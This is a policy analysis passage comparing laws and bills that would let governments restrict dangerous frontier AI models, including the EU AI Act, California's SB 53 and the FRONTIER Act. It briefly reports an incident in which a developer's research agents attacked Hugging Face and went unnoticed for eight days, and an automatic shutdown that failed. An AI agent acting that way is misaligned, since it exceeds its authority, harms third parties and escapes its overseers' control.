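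Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of damage and a pause would cost $20 million. If the pause would prevent 90 per cent of the damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of an accident is above about 2 per cent. If it would prevent only 30 per cent, the chance must be above about 7 per cent. This argument applies only to accidents, because stopping one company's training does much less to stop criminals who can download an open-weight model.

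OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it currently complies with the law, applies its risk process to released models and to internal use only "in some cases". In October the company asked governments to strengthen public testing before deployment. If deployment means release, such testing would have missed the research model that led the July attack.

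### Objections to oversight before release

Oversight could slow research, including research on safety. OpenAI said its new controls had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. If the government had to approve every experiment, developers might run fewer hacking tests and learn less about what their models can do. This is a good reason to limit the trigger to capable models that can use tools, and to require containment and reporting instead of a licence for each run.

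Developers also have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty excerpts from the models' raw reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI has since brought in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, describes the rules they work under on security, conflicts of interest and publication. Outsiders can evidently do useful work without publishing a company's methods. But OpenAI chose to let them in, and another developer could refuse. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum post about METR's report, proposed compulsory investigations for incidents above a preset severity.

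Internal use is harder to see than a release, which happens on a public date. If OpenAI took eight days to notice its own agents' attack, a regulator would have little chance of noticing sooner. The regulator could instead require complete records and inspect a sample of them. Control Room already tracks every research job that runs a model at OpenAI, so at least one developer should be able to produce such records. A company could still leave out a run it wanted to hide, so inspectors would also need to compare the records with the computing power used and talk to staff in private.

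Oversight before release could also concentrate knowledge in security agencies. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered under the executive order, also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence. If it saw unreleased models first, it might learn of software flaws that nobody else knew about and have a reason to keep them secret. A government could reduce this risk by sending containment reports to a civilian body and leaving only the classified hacking tests to the NSA. Civilian inspectors could check whether agents can reach the internet without knowing which foreign systems those agents could attack.

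## What laws and bills let governments do, and on what finding

Few AI laws give officials the power to stop a dangerous model. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but can't block a model's release. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. In the United States, only bills would create a power specifically for stopping dangerous models, which helps explain why the Commerce Department turned to export controls in June.

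The bills are far from becoming law. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, according to Hashim and colleagues. A bipartisan group released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

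The table compares the main laws and bills. The FRONTIER row follows the July text.

| Law or bill | Models covered | Finding needed to restrict a model | Who decides | What they may order, and for how long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, with no fixed end | EU courts |
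| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ training operations | None, since neither law allows a restriction | State attorneys general, for penalties | Fines only | State courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ training operations | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Limits on development, release or internal use, for 45 days and then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court |
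| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models, before internal or external use | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger for an emergency order | Commerce Secretary | A block on release, or an emergency halt | The sponsors promise "due process" |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | None, since a developer needs approval before release | A new regulator in Commerce | No release until approval | Presumably ordinary court review of agency decisions |
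| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A court, at the government's request | A block on release | Higher courts |

### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can raise or lower the threshold itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could only raise theirs, so they couldn't extend the law to models trained with fewer operations that became dangerous through better training methods.

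Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary European Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four risks, including cyber offence. They must also define measurable levels of capability and decide what risk they will accept at each. Because developers choose these thresholds themselves, two companies can treat equally capable models differently.

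Article 93 of the Act gives the Commission its strongest power, but oddly requires more specific evidence for milder measures than for a recall. The Commission can request measures that reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall if it considers this "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would still expect a recall to be proportionate to the danger, but a developer can't tell from the Act what test result would lead to one.

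A developer that ignores one of these requests can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also negotiate first and make the developer's promises binding. Anthropic made similar promises to the US government in June to get its models back, but without a public procedure.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 all came from the US government before that date, so they are not evidence of how quickly or strictly the Commission would act. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have had trouble using it against the internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

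### Publication duties in California and New York

California's legislators chose to gather evidence before restricting anything. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a response to the dilemma of acting too early or waiting too long. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to publish the evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

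Under California's SB 53, companies report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). Companies normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

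SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but its clause about helping people make weapons covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The definition might therefore not cover a model that guided criminals step by step through an attack on a power grid, even though it would cover a model that carried out the same attack alone. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons.

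Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under that clause. The July FRONTIER text drops the injury condition, so under it OpenAI would clearly have had to report a loss of control like the one in July.

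Neither state can stop a release. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, by up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised not to release a model at a certain capability level until outside testers had checked its safeguards, and then released one anyway, California could sue, but the model would stay on the market. The penalty is also small for a company that spends billions on training, and a developer can avoid this liability by promising less in its framework.

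### How an emergency order would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed American proposal for stopping a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The underlying harm is the same as in Anthropic's draft.

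The two proposals use "imminent" differently. The FRONTIER Act requires the *risk* to be present or impending, but the harm itself may be further off, so the Secretary could act before anybody plans an attack. Anthropic's draft, as Deccan Chronicle described it, requires the model to imminently risk the deaths or damage, which sounds much harder to prove. A judge might read the FRONTIER Act more narrowly, but its definition supports the broader reading.

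An order would proceed as follows:

- The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
- Within three days, the Secretary sends Congress a copy and the reasons.
- Within ten days, the developer may ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
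- The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner, unless a final order replaces it.
- A final order requires a full written finding and lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.

A developer could thus lose a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

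But the Secretary doesn't have to find that the order would reduce the danger. In terms of the rule *p × e × L > C*, the finding covers *p* and *L*, the probability and size of the harm, but not *e*, the share of the harm that a restriction would prevent, or *C*, the restriction's cost. An order against a model could therefore be lawful even if attackers could download an equally capable one.

Two clauses deal with help that people could get elsewhere, and they can conflict when the other source is another AI model. One counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available". The other excludes information that people can get from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. If Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro can already give the same help, an American developer would argue that the help is public. The Secretary could reply that Kimi doesn't count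 because it is a foundation model. Congress should state in the text whether help available from another foundation model counts as publicly available.

The bill also lets the Secretary decide whether to issue an order, since it says only that the Secretary "may" do so. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), licensed outside assessors must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must, however, lift an order once the risk has passed or the developer has met the order's conditions.

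The requirement to have such an assessor would apply only to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A company that had spent $12 billion but had only $4 billion in revenue would be exempt, however capable its model. The Secretary could still issue an order against it, but no licensed assessor would have a duty to warn of the danger.

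### Approval before release, and other proposals

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. If officials do nothing, the model stays unreleased, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it goes on sale. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay harmless models under the MONITOR Act and miss dangerous ones under the FRONTIER Act.

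The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

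*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill's emergency power targets models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would have the power to halt a model but not the standards meant to guide that decision. Open-weight models have been matching closed ones at hacking after about five months, so three generations could pass before most of the bill applies.

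The bills differ on who should test models. The SAFE draft relies on the government, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in its review of OpenAI's proposal that a private system would have to be built from scratch, and that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. This argument holds for independence from the companies but is weaker for independence from the administration, since the SAFE draft has the same department assess a model and ban it.

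Of the proposals, Anthropic's draft gives the government the least power. The Next Web reported in October that evaluators would need no licence and that officials could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from arbitrary orders better than the others do. But a judge would have to rule on a new model using contested test results, and the developer might release it during the case unless the court could act within hours.

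Two Senate proposals are less developed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. On 15 September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kennedy, a Republican, was about to introduce the bill, but the Senate had no timetable for a vote. A kill switch law could let officials order a shutdown, which requires some finding of danger, or it could make developers able to carry one out, which doesn't. The second is easier to justify, since OpenAI's own automatic shutdown failed in September.

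### State laws

Federal bills could also override the state laws already in force. The July FRONTIER text would have barred states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year ban on state laws about model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

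By December, however, none of the three House and Senate bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws, though the Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's would override some. Keeping the state laws matters most in the first years, because if a federal law cancelled them immediately but did not take effect for 18 months, developers would have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now.

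### The White House deadline for auditors

The administration is acting without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the federal Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), which started work in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Hiring an auditor is a passive measure whose effect depends on what the auditor can see, whether the auditor must report a serious danger to the government, and what follows a bad report. If the law required only that a company hire an auditor, the company could comply by signing a contract with a friendly firm on 30 December. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, gives officials 180 days just to write the rules for licensing assessors, including those on conflicts of interest.

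An executive order can't create a new fine for companies that refuse, so the SI Force would have to use a power Congress has already granted or rely on the government's influence as a customer, as with the "voluntary" review of new models. OpenAI will probably find the deadline easy to meet because several outside groups already work on its premises.

### Two test cases

Suppose one developer has a model that takes over every available cyber range in testing, but its safeguards hold against the best known jailbreaks. Another has a model that can't take over even the easiest simulated company network, but someone has published a universal jailbreak for it. The table gives the likely result under each law or bill.

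| Law or bill | Very capable model, sound safeguards | Modest model, universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Permits a restriction, though the safeguards weaken the case | Permits one if the Act covers the model, but a request to fix the safeguards is likelier |
| California and New York | Give no power to restrict | Give no power to restrict; California may fine a developer that broke its own framework |
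| FRONTIER Act | Permits an order if a catastrophic risk remains despite the safeguards | Probably forbids an order |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Permits a block if the danger is unacceptable | Permits a block if the model falls short of federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires the developer to wait for approval | Requires the same if the model is advanced enough |
| Anthropic's draft | Permits a block only if a court finds an imminent catastrophe | Almost certainly forbids a block |

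None of these laws and bills contains a full trigger, meaning a measured level at which officials must restrict a model. The MONITOR Act comes closest, but it holds back every covered model regardless of test results.

An order under the FRONTIER Act can apply to particular users or depend on whether specified safeguards are in place, which is useful for the very capable model. The Secretary could let the developer sell a version with safeguards but not one without them, or could restrict internal use until the company better protected the weights from theft. Banning the model outright would be hard to justify if outsiders couldn't get dangerous help from it.

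The FRONTIER Act would not cover the modest model because catastrophic harm has to arise from "a single incident". In the earlier example, a model helped 200,000 novices cause $500 million of extra damage, but each successful attack cost only $50,000. Even if the total rose to $5 billion, no single attack would come near the bill's threshold. The attacks that British officials saw in the autumn would probably fall outside the bill for the same reason.

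Leaving such models on sale is usually sensible, but an order to repair their safeguards would be far less disruptive than a suspension and could be worthwhile even if it prevented only a little harm. The European power to request risk-reducing measures suits this case better than the American emergency power.

### Checks on the power to restrict

The FRONTIER Act would have improved on the June suspension. It would have required Commerce to give Anthropic written reasons, state what would end the order, and notify Congress by 15 June. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing and seen all the information officials relied on. The evidence Anthropic described, a few minor and already known flaws, would hardly have supported a finding about $1 billion in damage.

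The courts would have helped developers less. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Commerce lifted the June restrictions after 18 days, so a similar suspension could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it. The Secretary also appoints the hearing officer. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a test that gives officials wide discretion on technical questions. A right to ask a judge for a ruling within, say, ten days would protect developers better, and the order could stay in force meanwhile.

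The public would also learn little about a short suspension, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders and explain any redactions, but would not have to publish provisional orders. Congress would receive both, and members could ask questions, but the bill gives them no vote on whether an order continues.

If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, a final order must include a technical assessment that uses them. But the emergency section doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so an official who wants more freedom can avoid this requirement by publishing none. Setting a deadline for publishing the methods, while keeping the test questions secret, would fix this.

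Outside assessors can check both the developer and the government if they are independent. The bill requires them to show their independence before they get a licence. They can lose the licence if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. They would also be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. Immunity may persuade more firms to do the work, since few could afford to insure against a billion-dollar disaster, but a careless assessor would risk little money beyond the loss of its licence. Since each developer picks and retains its own assessor, the regulator would have to watch for developers choosing the most lenient one.

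### When "cybersecurity" replaces a reason

Kristoffersen, writing in Lawfare in October 2026, objects that officials can cite "cybersecurity" instead of giving reasons. The word covers everything from a stolen password to an attack on a power grid, so an official who calls a model a cybersecurity risk hasn't said what the model can do, who would use it or why a restriction would help. Much of the evidence is secret, so the claim is hard to challenge.

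The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would require an order restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk to describe the acts or circumstances that create the danger with "reasonable particularity". The bill's procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. A developer could sue to stop an order that bypassed it.

But whether that clause applies depends on the reason officials give. In June, Commerce cited the risk of a "military-intelligence end use", not catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could do the same and claim that the FRONTIER Act didn't apply. To defeat that claim, the developer would have to argue that the government had really acted because it thought the model might cause a catastrophe, which would be awkward for the company. Congress could close this gap by applying the same procedure to any order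 that restricts a model because of its hacking ability, whichever statute officials cite.
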